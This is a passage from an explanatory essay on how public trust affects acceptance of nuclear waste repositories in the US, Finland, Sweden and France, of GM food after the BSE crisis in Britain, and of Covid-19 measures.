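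A low correlation might also understate the role of trust in Nevada, because correlations describe differences between individuals. If nearly everyone in the state distrusts the same department, trust cannot explain much of the difference between one resident and the next, even if shared distrust is a major reason the state opposes the project.

Sjöberg's figure also covers only perceived risk, whereas acceptance depends on benefits too. In *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, Bearth and Siegrist (2022) review research on the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster and conclude that acceptance of nuclear power fell mainly because people saw fewer benefits in it, and less because they saw more risk. Politicians had told them that clean and affordable alternatives were available.

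Nevadans saw few benefits in the repository, which would store waste from generating other states' electricity. The near absence of positive associations may therefore matter as much as the many frightening ones. It also suggests that better communication about safety, or even a more trusted department, would not have been enough to win acceptance.

### Asking for volunteers

Slovic and colleagues concluded in 1991 that the only workable option was to postpone the repository and keep the fuel in casks at the power stations. Others wanted to replace the Energy Department with a new organisation, or to give state, local and tribal governments a strong voice in choosing and overseeing a site. A Canadian official argued that no site should go ahead without public consent. Finland and Sweden have since made much more progress than the United States.

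In 2026 the Energy Department tried a voluntary approach, inviting states to express interest in hosting "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which might combine waste disposal with fuel factories, reactors and data centres. The department's *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (2026) reports 28 applications from 26 states. In July the department chose Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho as possible hosts. It estimates that a campus could attract up to $50 billion in investment and create nearly 25,000 jobs.

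This response differs greatly from Nevada's, but it came from state governments, and residents may disagree. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana told Acharya that he would need to learn a lot more before supporting the idea. In Utah, some people are still suspicious of the government's nuclear plans because of its false assurances about fallout.

West Virginia volunteered but repeated the old mistake of leaving local people out of the decision. State officials offered several locations, including a quarry near the historic town of Harpers Ferry, and residents and local officials learned of this only after the state had applied. They objected, and the governor withdrew the state from the programme, according to Homeland Security News Wire.

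Yucca Mountain remains the only permanent site that federal law allows. Pahrump Valley Times' *Nevada senators want to ensure Yucca Mountain nuclear repository 'remains dead'* reports that the Energy Department told a Las Vegas newspaper that Congress would probably have to change this part of the law. Nevada's two senators, both Democrats, planned to introduce a bill to do so on 4 August, according to Portuondo's *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal* (2026). The state's Republican governor, Joe Lombardo, also wants to end the project. In Pahrump Valley Times' *'Yucca Mountain is dead'*, he welcomes the new programme as a sign that the government is finally willing to look elsewhere.

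## Nuclear decisions that were accepted: Finland, Sweden and France

Nevada's opposition has helped keep the United States from opening a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain. Finland and Sweden have each chosen a site for the same kind of waste with the consent of the host municipality. France has no repository for its most dangerous waste, but in the 1970s and 1980s it built enough reactors to supply most of its electricity.

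### Finland: Eurajoki and the right to refuse

In the 1980s, Teollisuuden Voima, which runs the Olkiluoto nuclear power station on Finland's west coast, began testing bedrock to find a site for spent fuel. According to NS Energy's *Spent Nuclear Fuel*, Parliament banned the import and export of spent fuel in 1994, so Fortum, the country's other nuclear operator, needed a site in Finland too. The two companies set up a joint firm, Posiva, which chose Olkiluoto in 1999.

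Under Finnish law, a nuclear facility needs a decision-in-principle, then a construction licence, and then an operating licence. The decision-in-principle is a political judgment about whether the project is good for society as a whole. The Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 let the host municipality veto a project at this first stage, and neither the government nor Parliament could override the veto.

Olkiluoto is in the municipality of Eurajoki, whose council voted 20 to 7 in favour in January 2000. Parliament ratified the government's decision the following year by 159 votes to 3.

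The council had publicly opposed burying spent fuel in Eurajoki, but it changed its position during the 1990s. By then the municipality had lived with reactors for more than a decade and earned much of its income from property tax on them. In 1999 Posiva also agreed to lease a manor house that Eurajoki had used as a home for old people, and to lend the municipality money for a new home for them. Critics can fairly say that the company bought support. But Eurajoki could bargain because it was free to refuse, whereas pollsters asked Nevadans about making a deal after Congress had chosen their state.

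The safety authority, STUK, can also stop a project. STUK's *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi* explains that the government can grant an operating licence only if STUK's opinion is favourable. Posiva applied in December 2021, and the ministry wanted STUK's opinion by the end of 2023 but extended the deadline three times. Posiva had replaced the clay that is meant to slow the spread of radioactive material, and STUK wanted proof that the new clay would work for at least tens of thousands of years.

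STUK finally gave a favourable opinion in August 2026. According to Demokraatti's *Ympäristöministeri* (2026), the climate minister, Sari Multala, then expected no problems now that STUK was in favour, and predicted that the government would grant the licence unanimously. This suggests that politicians give STUK's judgment a lot of weight.

The government granted the licence on 22 October 2026, as Posiva's *Historiallinen päätös* (2026) announced. It is the first operating licence for a spent fuel repository anywhere. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that Posiva may bury up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters, and expects to continue into the 2120s. The repository cannot open until STUK has inspected it, and Posiva has given no starting date.

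Finland has been rewriting the law that gave Eurajoki its veto. Under a bill described in World Nuclear News' *Finland looks to reform nuclear energy legislation*, the government would make the decision-in-principle and only report it to Parliament. Kuntaliitto (2025), the association of Finnish municipalities, commented on an earlier draft that required the host's consent for construction licences. It wanted consent to be required for the decision-in-principle too, if the site was already known. Eurajoki made the same demand, and Loviisan kaupunki, the city that hosts Finland's other nuclear power station, supported it. In a June 2026 debate recorded in Eduskunta's *Punkt i protokollet PR 64/2026 rd* (2026), opponents of the bill also wanted to keep the early veto.

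Parliament has since approved a new act (Eduskunta, *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 110/2026 vp*, 2026). A company may spend years and a great deal of money between the first decision and the construction licence, so a council that could veto a project only at the end would be under much more pressure to agree. Eurajoki accepted the repository but still wants to be able to refuse the next project early.

### Sweden: failed attempts, then volunteers

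SKB, a waste firm owned by Sweden's nuclear companies, at first chose places to drill without asking the people who lived there. Protests followed. At Kynnefjäll, in western Sweden, residents kept watch over a hill from 1980 to 2000 to prevent drilling.

In 1992 SKB wrote to every municipality in Sweden asking for volunteers. Two in the far north, Storuman and Malå, allowed it to study whether they might be suitable and then held referendums. About 71% of voters in Storuman rejected further work in 1995, as did 54% in Malå in 1997, and SKB left both.

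SKB then concentrated on municipalities that had nuclear facilities or were near them. Tierp declined test drilling in 2002, but Oskarshamn and Tierp's neighbour Östhammar, which both had nuclear power stations, agreed. In 2009 SKB chose Forsmark, in Östhammar. Shortly before, the nuclear companies had promised the two municipalities development projects worth up to 2 billion kronor, with about three-quarters of the value going to the one that did not get the repository. This made it harder to describe the money as a bribe for taking the waste.

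Swedish law requires the host council's consent, although the government can override a refusal if the project is of great national importance and no other suitable site is available. The government did not need to do so, because Östhammar's council voted 38 to 7 in favour in October 2020. The government approved the repository in January 2022, and construction began in January 2025. SKB expects to start burying fuel in the 2030s.

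Research continues during construction, and in June 2026 the government approved the next stage of the national research programme, according to Regeringskansliet's *Regeringen godkänner fortsatt program för slutförvar* (2026). The new rock caverns described in World Nuclear News' *Skanska contracted for Swedish repository expansion work* (2026) are for a separate repository at Forsmark, for waste that is less radioactive.

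### France: high perceived risk and high trust

In a 2000 paper, Paul Slovic and several colleagues compared French and American opinion using surveys from the early 1990s. French respondents rated nuclear power at least as dangerous as Americans did, but they had more trust in the government, scientists and engineers who ran it, and were more willing to leave decisions to experts. Slovic argued that this trust made the danger tolerable.

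The French also saw a greater need for nuclear power than Americans did. France had little oil or gas of its own, and it expanded its nuclear programme after the oil crisis of 1973. Because trust and perceived need were both higher in France, the surveys cannot show how much each contributed to acceptance.

An American experiment suggests that fear of nuclear power does not always lead people to reject it. The National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023) describes how researchers asked 1,226 Americans to choose a mix of energy sources for 2050 that would halve greenhouse gas emissions. Everyone received the same information about each source's performance and its risks to life and health, but only half were told the sources' names. Participants who did not know which source was nuclear used it for about 26% of electricity, compared with about 19%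 among those who did. The word "nuclear" put people off, but 19% is still about the share that nuclear power already supplies in the United States.

The French also accepted nuclear power less willingly than one might infer from the number of reactors. Local councils had no veto, and the safety regulator did not become independent of the government until 2006. A demonstrator died in 1977 during a protest against the Creys-Malville reactor, and resistance at Plogoff, in Brittany, led a new president to cancel a power station there in 1981. Some people elsewhere may have put up with reactors because they saw no way to stop them.

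Recent surveys only partly support Slovic's explanation. French polls since the 2022 energy crisis have found majorities supporting nuclear power and new reactors. But Sciences Po's annual survey of political trust usually finds that only about three in ten people trust the government. The barometer of IRSN, the state's former radiation safety institute, has repeatedly found that only a minority believe the authorities tell the truth about nuclear risks. The French may still trust engineers more than politicians, just as Americans trust scientists more than politicians. But nuclear power regained its popularity while general trust in the state was very low, which suggests that such trust is not the main reason people support it.

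The National Academies report also says French support had weakened over the previous two decades, and it attributes the renewed interest to energy security and domestic politics. When gas became scarce and expensive, people had a new reason to want reactors, whatever they thought of those in charge.

Trust in French engineers did not extend to burying waste either. In the late 1980s the state began investigating four possible sites and met such strong local resistance that the prime minister suspended the work in 1990. A 1991 law required more research and consultation. The repository planned near Bure, a village in eastern France, still has no construction licence and faces opposition.

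### Which explanation fits best?

The four common explanations for why these decisions were accepted are general trust in the state, a competent and separate regulator, the right to refuse, and familiarity with existing plants together with the income they bring. Eurajoki and Östhammar had all four, so we cannot tell from the successful cases alone which of these mattered, and the places that refused are more informative.

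| Place | General trust in the state | Separate regulator | Local right to refuse | Nuclear power station nearby | Response to a repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurajoki | High | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accepted |
| Östhammar | High | Yes | Yes, with an exception | Yes | Accepted |
| Storuman and Malå | High | Yes | Yes, with an exception | No | Refused |
| French sites, 1987–1990 | Higher than in the US | No | No | Mostly no | Resisted |
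| Nevada | Low | Yes | No, Congress could override it | No | Resisted |

General trust in the state was not enough. Storuman and Malå had the same national government, regulator and legal rights as Östhammar, yet they voted no. Trust may still have helped indirectly. A Finnish or Swedish project takes more than 40 years from the first survey to the first burial, and people who expected every new government to break its predecessor's promises would have little reason to agree at the start.

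A separate regulator was not enough to secure trust either. Nevadans distrusted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission even though it was legally independent. STUK's record of making a company wait is more persuasive than legal independence. STUK's own separation is also incomplete. Its *IAEA:n arvio* (2026) reports that International Atomic Energy Agency experts who visited in November 2026 wanted a clearer division between STUK's work as a regulator and the running of the state's store for radioactive waste.

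The right to refuse is a better-supported explanation. It obliged Posiva and SKB to look for places that might agree, and it made volunteering less risky, because a council could allow drilling and still back out. Slovic's students expected to trust a nuclear plant more if a local board could close it. But this right does not make people say yes, as SKB learned in Storuman and Malå. It also cannot explain acceptance of reactors in France, where towns had no such right.

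Familiarity best explains which places agreed. In Finland, too, surveys in the late 1990s found majority support in Eurajoki and Loviisa, which both had reactors, but not in the two other candidate municipalities, which had none. The psychologist Nick Pidgeon, in the National Academies' *Understanding the Societal Challenges Facing Nuclear Power* (2022), attributes the more positive views in communities with reactors to visible benefits, consultation and trust in local managers. Residents may also know people who work at the plant. Their worries about safety do not disappear, and Pidgeon notes that these worries can resurface at times of tension.

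People near a plant may also have different concerns from everyone else. TNO's *Public trust in nuclear energy requires an adaptive policy approach* (2025), a summary of a Dutch study, reports that nearby residents often think about quality of life and local planning. A company can negotiate over these matters but can do little about a general dread of radiation.

But support in reactor towns may reflect who lives there rather than the effect of living near a reactor. People who strongly dislike nuclear power are less likely to move to such a town, and those whose wages depend on it are more likely to stay. Fairness is another possible reason for acceptance. Much of the waste that Eurajoki agreed to bury was already stored there, beside the reactors that had produced it, whereas Nevada would have received waste from other states.

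Familiarity seems to have made a few municipalities willing to consider a repository, and the right to refuse let companies find them without forcing a repository on anyone. Trust in the state and its regulator probably helped the agreements survive decades of changing governments. This interpretation is based on a few places, and some of the votes were close. In Malå, a swing of about five points would have reversed the result.

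### The case for vigilance

High trust may help a country settle a difficult decision, but Markku Lehtonen, an energy policy researcher at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, and several colleagues argue that more trust is not always better. SciPod's *Understanding Trust, Mistrust, and Distrust in the Nuclear Sector* summarises their argument. They distinguish distrust from mistrust, which leads people to wait, ask questions and look for more information before deciding. They call the useful form of mistrust "civic vigilance".

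Nuclear expertise belongs to a small group of insiders, so their shared errors may go unnoticed if no outsider has the knowledge or the wish to check. Lehtonen and colleagues point out that independent regulators exist because people do not fully trust the industry. Yet a regulator can do its job only if people trust it.

Finland and Spain both have little independent nuclear expertise, for opposite reasons. Finns have great faith in the state and exceptional trust in their safety authority, and the country has had no major nuclear accident, so few people have felt a need for rival experts. In Spain, people deeply mistrust state institutions and politicians use nuclear questions to attack each other, so evidence-based argument has had little room to develop. Suspicion alone therefore does not produce vigilance, because critics also need money, access to information and someone who will listen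 to them.

In France and Sweden the state has provided some of this by giving independent experts stable funding and a formal role in decisions. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the French authorities played down the fallout that had reached the country, so citizens founded their own radiation laboratory, CRIIRAD. Parents in St. Louis had done much the same when they sent in baby teeth for testing.

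The Swedish repository is the best example of what critics can contribute. Sweden and Finland both plan to seal their spent fuel in copper canisters. Some Swedish researchers argued that copper might corrode faster underground than SKB expected, and environmental groups with public funding took up the issue. In 2018 an environmental court advised the government not to approve the repository without better evidence on the canisters, although the nuclear regulator had recommended approval. SKB had to provide more research, which delayed the project. Local support survived the challenge, and Östhammar's council voted for the repository in 2020.

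Defenders of Finland's approach can answer that STUK was vigilant enough by itself. With little outside pressure, it held up the licence for more than two years, largely over questions about long-term safety. That is good evidence of competence, but STUK may still have overlooked something that a well-funded critic would have found.

Lehtonen and colleagues based their comparison of countries mostly on interviews with experts and interested groups, so it cannot measure how much vigilance improves safety. They also do not say when useful mistrust becomes distrust that prevents any decision. Sweden handled mistrust by funding its critics and hearing them before the final vote. Finland has less experience of doing this, and any serious mistake in its repository would probably be discovered long after the people who approved it had died.

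## Mad cow disease and genetically modified food in Britain

Finland's nuclear regulator could make a company wait for years because promoting nuclear power was not its job. Britain's Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, by contrast, supported farmers and the food industry but also shared responsibility for food safety. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar dual role when it both tested bombs and told people that the tests were safe. In the late 1980s, the ministry's two duties came into conflict over beef.

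### Ministers' assurances about beef

Government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in November 1986. It is a fatal brain disease that spread through feed containing the remains of infected cattle. The government banned such feed in 1988. In February 1989 an expert working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood judged it most unlikely that BSE would affect people, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if it was wrong. Ministers often repeated the reassurance without the warning, though in November 1989 they banned the use of cattle brain, spinal cord and certain other organs in human food as a precaution.

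In May 1990, soon after a cat had died of a disease similar to mad cow disease, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. For almost six more years, ministers continued to say that beef was safe. On 20 March 1996, the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease in humans. They had most likely caught it by eating infected beef products before the 1989 ban. The European Union banned exports of British beef a week later.

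The new disease has killed 178 people in Britain, far fewer than some scientists feared in 1996. Nobody could have known the number at the time, and officials had left this uncertainty out of their assurances.

### What the Phillips inquiry concluded

A three-person inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips concluded in October 2000 that the government had not lied, because ministers and officials had sincerely believed that the risk to people was remote. They had also feared that the public would overreact, so they set out to reassure people, which the inquiry judged a mistake. When Dorrell made his announcement, people felt betrayed.

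Ministers had known since February 1988 that some civil servants were worried about human health, according to an MP's speech in Hansard (2001), the official record of Parliament. The government did not make those worries public because it did not trust people to understand risk and uncertainty. AEC officials had made a similar assumption about people living downwind of the Nevada tests.

Reassurance also made the precautions less effective. The Independent's *Public misled over BSE* quotes the inquiry's finding that people who could see the risk objectively still felt "in their heart of hearts" that it would never happen. Slaughterhouses and inspectors who had heard that beef was safe anyway had little reason to remove every piece of spinal cord, and enforcement of the 1989 ban was lax for years. According to the MP's speech, the inquiry thought a political preference for deregulation had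 worsened the poor enforcement.

The inquiry wanted governments to act before they were certain and to admit their uncertainty. It also criticised scientific advisers, who had repeatedly toned down their assessments for fear of causing alarm. Admitting doubt is awkward for any government, since it may frighten people about a danger that turns out to be small. Phillips argued that people would be more likely to believe reassurance from a government that had been open about earlier doubts. The inquiry had good evidence that reassurance had failed, but it could only infer that openness would have worked better.

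One episode suggests that people who had felt misled did not automatically welcome stricter rules. In December 1997 a new government banned the sale of beef on the bone, although its advisers thought the remaining risk was tiny. Some butchers and restaurants openly defied the ban. A Scottish hotelier served beef on the bone at a dinner, and a court threw out the case against him. Ministers had been cautious this time, but many people thought they should be free to take such a small risk. The government lifted the ban after two years.

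### A separate food agency

The main reform came before the inquiry reported. The Food Standards Act of 1999 created the Food Standards Agency, which began work in April 2000. It answers to Parliament through health ministers rather than agriculture ministers, may publish its advice to the government, and holds its board meetings in public. In 2001 the government merged the agriculture ministry into a new department for the environment, food and rural affairs.

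The trade publication Just Food soon credited the agency with giving the independent, straightforward advice that had been missing during the BSE crisis. But not everyone saw the agency as neutral, even though it was independent of farmers. Its first chairman, the zoologist John Krebs, annoyed supporters of organic food by saying there was no evidence that it was healthier. In 2005, a review by the Labour peer Brenda Dean found that many of the people it consulted thought the agency favoured genetically modified food and was biased against organic food.

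### Did distrust spread from beef to GM food?

Genetically modified (GM) crops contain genes that scientists have added or altered, often to help the plant survive a weedkiller or resist insects. They have no connection with BSE, but the same ministries and expert committees had to tell the public that both beef and GM food were safe. The STEPS Centre, a research group at the University of Sussex, argues that a series of food scares had stripped away public trust before the GM controversy began.

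The timing complicates this explanation. Two supermarket chains began selling a GM tomato purée in February 1996, a month before Dorrell's announcement. They labelled it clearly and priced it below ordinary purée, and it sold well for more than two years. In the European Commission's Eurobarometer survey of autumn 1996, about two-thirds of British people with a definite opinion supported GM food. By the end of 1999, fewer than half did. If the loss of trust over beef had been enough to turn people against GM food, support should already have been low in 1996.

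Several other things happened between the two surveys. American soya reached Britain with GM and ordinary beans mixed together, so shoppers could not tell whether they were eating GM soya. In August 1998 the biochemist Arpad Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats, and in 1999 American researchers reported that pollen from GM maize could kill monarch butterfly caterpillars. Other scientists disputed what both studies meant, but newspapers were by then campaigning against "Frankenstein food", and supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products.

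BSE probably still mattered. Researchers at Lancaster University ran focus groups on GM food in late 1996, and participants brought up BSE when explaining why they doubted official assurances. People could evidently hold these doubts and still tell a pollster they supported GM food. The doubts would become more important once scientists disagreed in public and people had to decide whom to believe.

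BSE was not necessary for opposition to GM food, however. More than 1.2 million Austrians signed a petition against GM food in 1997, four years before Austria found its first case of BSE. Distrust caused by the BSE crisis may therefore have strengthened British opposition without being its main cause.

### GM Nation

The government and the biotechnology industry had agreed that nobody would grow GM crops commercially until large field trials were complete. The government also paid for a national debate, called GM Nation, before making a decision. An independent board led by Malcolm Grant, a law professor, ran the debate in June and July 2003.

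The organisers started with workshops in which ordinary people, rather than experts, chose the issues for the debate. Hansard (2003) lists how the board then collected opinions: six regional launch meetings, a feedback form available on paper or online, and focus groups that met twice so that participants could think about the subject in between. Local groups held hundreds of further meetings. About 37,000 people returned forms, but only 77 took part in the focus groups.

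FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003) reports that the board summarized the results in seven messages. The first was that people were generally uneasy about GM, both about whether the food was safe and about broader social and political questions. The board also found little support for growing GM crops soon, widespread mistrust of the government and multinational companies, and a desire for more research. More than half of people said on the forms that they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain.

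Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003) highlighted the finding that people's attitudes hardened as they learned more. This contradicts the common belief that ignorance causes opposition to new technology, but the evidence for the finding was weak. People who already felt strongly were more likely to read about GM food and attend meetings, and the focus groups were small.

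The review board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had approved recombinant DNA research after long study, but it considered only laboratory safety. The British debate also covered who would profit from GM crops and whether anyone needed them, and more information about safety would not settle those questions.

### Who took part, and did it matter?

An industry body, the Agricultural Biotechnology Council, complained that campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80% of the forms. Grant rejected the claim, according to *Britain delivers overwhelming verdict*, an article on GMWatch, a website that campaigns against GM crops. Even without an organised campaign, people who choose to fill in a form are unlikely to be typical of the public.

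A team of academics led by the psychologist Nick Pidgeon evaluated the debate and commissioned its own survey from the polling company MORI. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) puts overall opposition to GM food in the survey at 36%. The question differed from those on the forms, so the figures are not directly comparable, but wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Pidgeon nevertheless said the team's findings broadly agreed with those of GM Nation. The survey found few enthusiasts, and many people had no firm view.

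The evaluation also criticised how the government and the board had run the debate. GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised* quotes its judgment that most of the aims were too vague to measure and that the board had produced its report in haste and with too little money. Ministers' statements may also have added to the widespread belief that the debate would not affect policy. MPs on the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee called the debate "an opportunity missed", according to GMWatch's *Government face GM debate criticism* (2003), but the committee's report, *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003), also described it as innovative.

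Teaching material from the Open University adds that the debate was rushed and came too late. It ended before the field trial results were ready, so people had to discuss the effects on wildlife without the best evidence. The results, published that October, showed that weed control in GM beet and oilseed rape was worse for wildlife than weed control in the conventional crops, while in GM maize it was better.

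### The rules for GM and gene-edited crops

In March 2004 the government said there was no scientific case for a complete ban and that it would judge each crop separately. It opposed growing the beet and rape, but approved one type of maize on strict conditions. The manufacturer, Bayer, withdrew the maize a few weeks later, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. No farmer has grown a GM crop commercially in Britain since.

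From April 2004, new European rules required a label on food if more than 0.9% of an ingredient came from an approved GM source. Meat and milk from animals that had eaten GM feed did not need one, and British farmers have continued to use large amounts of imported GM soya. The government's decision on crops was close to what participants in the public debate had wanted, but the field trials gave ministers a separate reason to make it, so it is hard to say how much difference the debate made.

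EU and British law have since diverged on gene editing, which alters a plant's existing DNA, often without adding genes from another species. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that gene-edited organisms came under the GM rules. After leaving the EU, Britain passed the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023, which exempts an organism from those rules if its genetic changes could have arisen through traditional breeding or natural processes.

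The detailed regulations came into force in November 2025, so 2026 is the first full year companies can use the new system. They apply only to plants and only in England. A developer must notify the environment department, whose scientific advisers consider whether the plant qualifies. The developer also needs authorisation from the Food Standards Agency before selling the plant as food. Approved products go on a public register, but shops do not have to label them.

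Most individuals who answered a government consultation in 2021 wanted gene-edited organisms to stay under the GM rules. Ministers changed the rules anyway, though the respondents were self-selected, like the people who filled in the GM Nation forms. Food Standards Agency research found that consumers generally wanted labels on gene-edited food. The new system's lack of labels is a risk, because people who later discover that they have been eating gene-edited food may feel it was hidden from them, as many did with GM soya.

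England may not keep its separate rules for long. In December 2025, negotiators agreed to relax the EU's rules for many gene-edited plants, and Britain has been negotiating a trade agreement under which it would follow much of the EU's food law.

### Bad news and prior beliefs

Pidgeon and another psychologist, Wouter Poortinga, tested more closely than anyone else in Britain whether people rejected GM food because they distrusted the authorities after BSE.

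In a 2004 study, Poortinga and Pidgeon asked 396 people how good and bad news about GM food would affect their trust. Bad news had the larger effect, as in Slovic's experiment with students. But people's reactions depended on what they already thought of GM food, and news had more influence when it fitted those beliefs.

An invented example shows how this can make average trust fall more after bad news than it rises after good news. Suppose that 70 people dislike GM food and 30 like it. Each critic loses three points of trust after bad news and gains one after good news, while each supporter loses one and gains three. Bad news then lowers average trust by 2.4 points, and good news raises it by 1.6. The drop is larger because critics outnumber supporters.

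### Is trust a cause or a consequence?

In *Trust in risk regulation*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005) used three sets of British survey data to compare two explanations of why people who trust regulators are more willing to accept GM food.

In the causal chain model, trust comes first. A shopper who trusts the regulator believes its statement that a GM tomato is safe. The shopper then sees less risk and more benefit in the tomato, and so is willing to accept it. In the associationist model, the shopper starts with a general feeling about GM food. Someone who finds the idea unpleasant will tend to call it risky, see little benefit in it, reject it and distrust whoever approves it. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic, in which people use an overall good or bad feeling to answer more specific questions.

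The two models can produce the same survey results. Suppose that half of a group of 200 people like GM food and half dislike it. Among those who like it, 80% trust the regulator and 80% accept the food. Among those who dislike it, both figures are 20%. Within each half, trust has no effect on acceptance.

| | Trust and accept | Trust but do not accept | Accept without trust | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
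| 100 people who like GM food | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 100 people who dislike it | 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 |
| All 200 people | 68 | 32 | 32 | 68 |

A pollster who did not ask about liking would see only the bottom row, where 68 of the 100 people who trust the regulator accept the food, compared with 32 of the 100 who do not trust it. The correlation between trust and acceptance is 0.36. But the bottom row and the correlation would be the same if trust itself raised a person's chance of accepting GM food from 32% to 68%.

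The difference matters to a government considering setting up a more trustworthy regulator. Suppose the new regulator wins the trust of all 200 people. The number who accept GM food should rise from 100 to 136 if trust causes acceptance, but stay at 100 if liking causes both.

Poortinga and Pidgeon's results favoured the associationist model. They concluded that trust was an expression of people's acceptance of GM food rather than a cause of it. People's general feelings also accounted for much of the relationships among trust, perceived risk, perceived benefit and acceptance.

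This is good evidence that not every correlation with trust proves that trust has an influence, but it does not rule out the causal chain, because trust might affect the general feeling itself. If BSE made people distrust food regulators, and that distrust made them dislike GM food, trust would still seem to have no effect among people who liked GM food equally. Trust and liking could also strengthen each other. Rousselière and Rousselière (2009), who analysed a European survey, warned that people may form their views on trust, risk and acceptance at the same time.

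Later research has not settled how much trust affects acceptance of GM food. *Why Rational Argument Fails* (Mallinson, 2018) found that institutional trust was associated with acceptance but had only a minor influence, while a belief in the sanctity of food directly reduced acceptance. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) gives trust a larger role. It reviews several studies in which people who trusted scientists and regulators were more accepting of GM food, and calls distrust a compelling explanation for opposition in developed countries. But most of that evidence is correlational, so the associationist model could also explain it.

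In Zhang and Dafoe's own 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, trust in the organisations that develop and manage AI did not predict support for developing it. This fits poorly with both models, because trust and support should be correlated if trust causes support or if a general liking for AI causes both. Most people in 2018 may not yet have connected AI with particular organisations, which could explain the result.

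### What would show that trust is a cause?

An experiment would be the most direct way to test whether trust in a regulator makes people more willing to accept GM crops. Researchers could describe the same crop to all participants, then tell a randomly chosen half that its regulator had promptly published bad results in the past, and the other half that the regulator had hidden them. If the first group accepted the crop more readily, trust would be the likely cause. The researchers would have to make sure that the description of the regulator did not change beliefs about the crop in other ways, such as by suggesting that the crop had a hidden defect.

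A second experiment could test the reverse, whether liking the crop makes people trust the regulator more, by changing only the crop's benefits. Slovic, Melissa Finucane and colleagues did something similar for perceived risk in 2000. They found that telling people about a technology's benefits could make it seem less risky, even though the information didn't cover risk. Both experiments might find an effect, because trust and liking can each affect the other.

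Experiments with invented regulators cannot reproduce years of experience with a real one. To study the effects of that experience, researchers would need to question the same people before and after an event that damaged trust in regulators but revealed nothing about the technology. Dorrell's announcement in March 1996 was close to ideal for this purpose. If the people whose trust fell furthest had then turned against GM food more than others with the same initial views, that would have been strong evidence that losing trust caused the opposition and that distrust had spread from beef to GM food. The Eurobarometer surveys cannot show this, because each used a different sample of people.

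### Critical trust

Governments should not necessarily seek as much trust as possible, even if more trust did lead to more acceptance. In 2003 Poortinga and Pidgeon examined how British people viewed government regulation of five risks: climate change, mobile phone radiation, radioactive waste, GM food and genetic testing. The answers fell along two separate dimensions. One was general trust, which covered whether people thought the government was competent, caring, fair and open. The other was scepticism about how it made and carried out its policies.

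Since trust and scepticism are separate, a person can score high on both, which Poortinga and Pidgeon call critical trust. Someone with high trust and low scepticism mostly accepts official decisions, while someone with low trust and high scepticism may reject them whatever the regulator does. Poortinga and Pidgeon argued that critical but involved citizens may often be better for society than fully trusting ones. BSE supports their view, since if more people had been willing to question the official assurances, they might have exposed the poor enforcement in slaughterhouses sooner.

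The survey behind this work, which questioned 1,547 adults in July 2002, suggests that many people combined reliance with doubt. Ipsos' *Trust In The Government Low* reports that only 12% thought science did more harm than good, but 60% thought funders' interests often put scientists' independence at risk. At least 48% therefore worried about scientists' independence without agreeing that science did more harm than good. Taylor-Gooby, in *Social Divisions of Trust*, sees GM Nation as part of a wider change in which people defer less to official judgments and expect more say in them.

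Attitudes to government were very similar across the five risks, but people distinguished between regulators. Walls, Pidgeon and colleagues (2004) ran 30 focus groups on British safety regulators for *Critical trust* and found that participants viewed the Health and Safety Executive and the Railways Inspectorate very differently, although the two were institutionally related. Many participants knew little about either body, so they reasoned from what they thought its job was, what pressures they thought it faced and what kind of danger it dealt with.

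## Covid-19: trust in scientists, health rules and virus research

Most research on GM food studied people's opinions. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments asked people to stay at home, wear masks and get vaccinated, so researchers could also study how trust relates to what people do.

### Trust and infections in 177 countries

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. The researchers estimated infections, including unreported ones, and adjusted the totals for national income, altitude, the seasons and other background conditions. They then tested 28 national characteristics, one at a time, for a link with the adjusted infection rate.

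Countries with high scores for pandemic preparedness did no better than others. Infections were lower where people trusted the government more, and the link with social trust was even stronger. If these links were causal, the world would have had an estimated 12.9% fewer infections if every country had at least as much trust in government as Denmark, and 40.3% fewer if every country had at least as much social trust. Denmark ranks above about three-quarters of countries on trust. Trust in science had no clear link with infections.

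Among richer countries, which had better access to vaccines, those with more trust in government or more social trust had also vaccinated a larger share of their people by September 2021.

The 40.3% figure does not show that trust prevented infections, and Bollyky and colleagues say they did not design the study to identify causes. Countries with low social trust also tend to have more inequality and corruption, and testing each characteristic separately cannot show which one matters. The trust surveys ran from 2017 to 2021, so the pandemic may have changed the answers in some countries. The infection rates are also estimates, ranging from 1 per 1,000 people in China to 988 per 1,000 in Afghanistan.

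An American comparison, *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States*, avoids one of these problems by using surveys from 2002 to 2018, before the pandemic. It found that places with more social trust had lower death rates. But trust can also help a virus spread, because people who trust one another mix more freely and may infect each other sooner. A review, *Covid-19: did higher trust societies fare better?*, describes a cross-country comparison in which infections peaked early where trust was either low or high.

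### Following the same people through 2020

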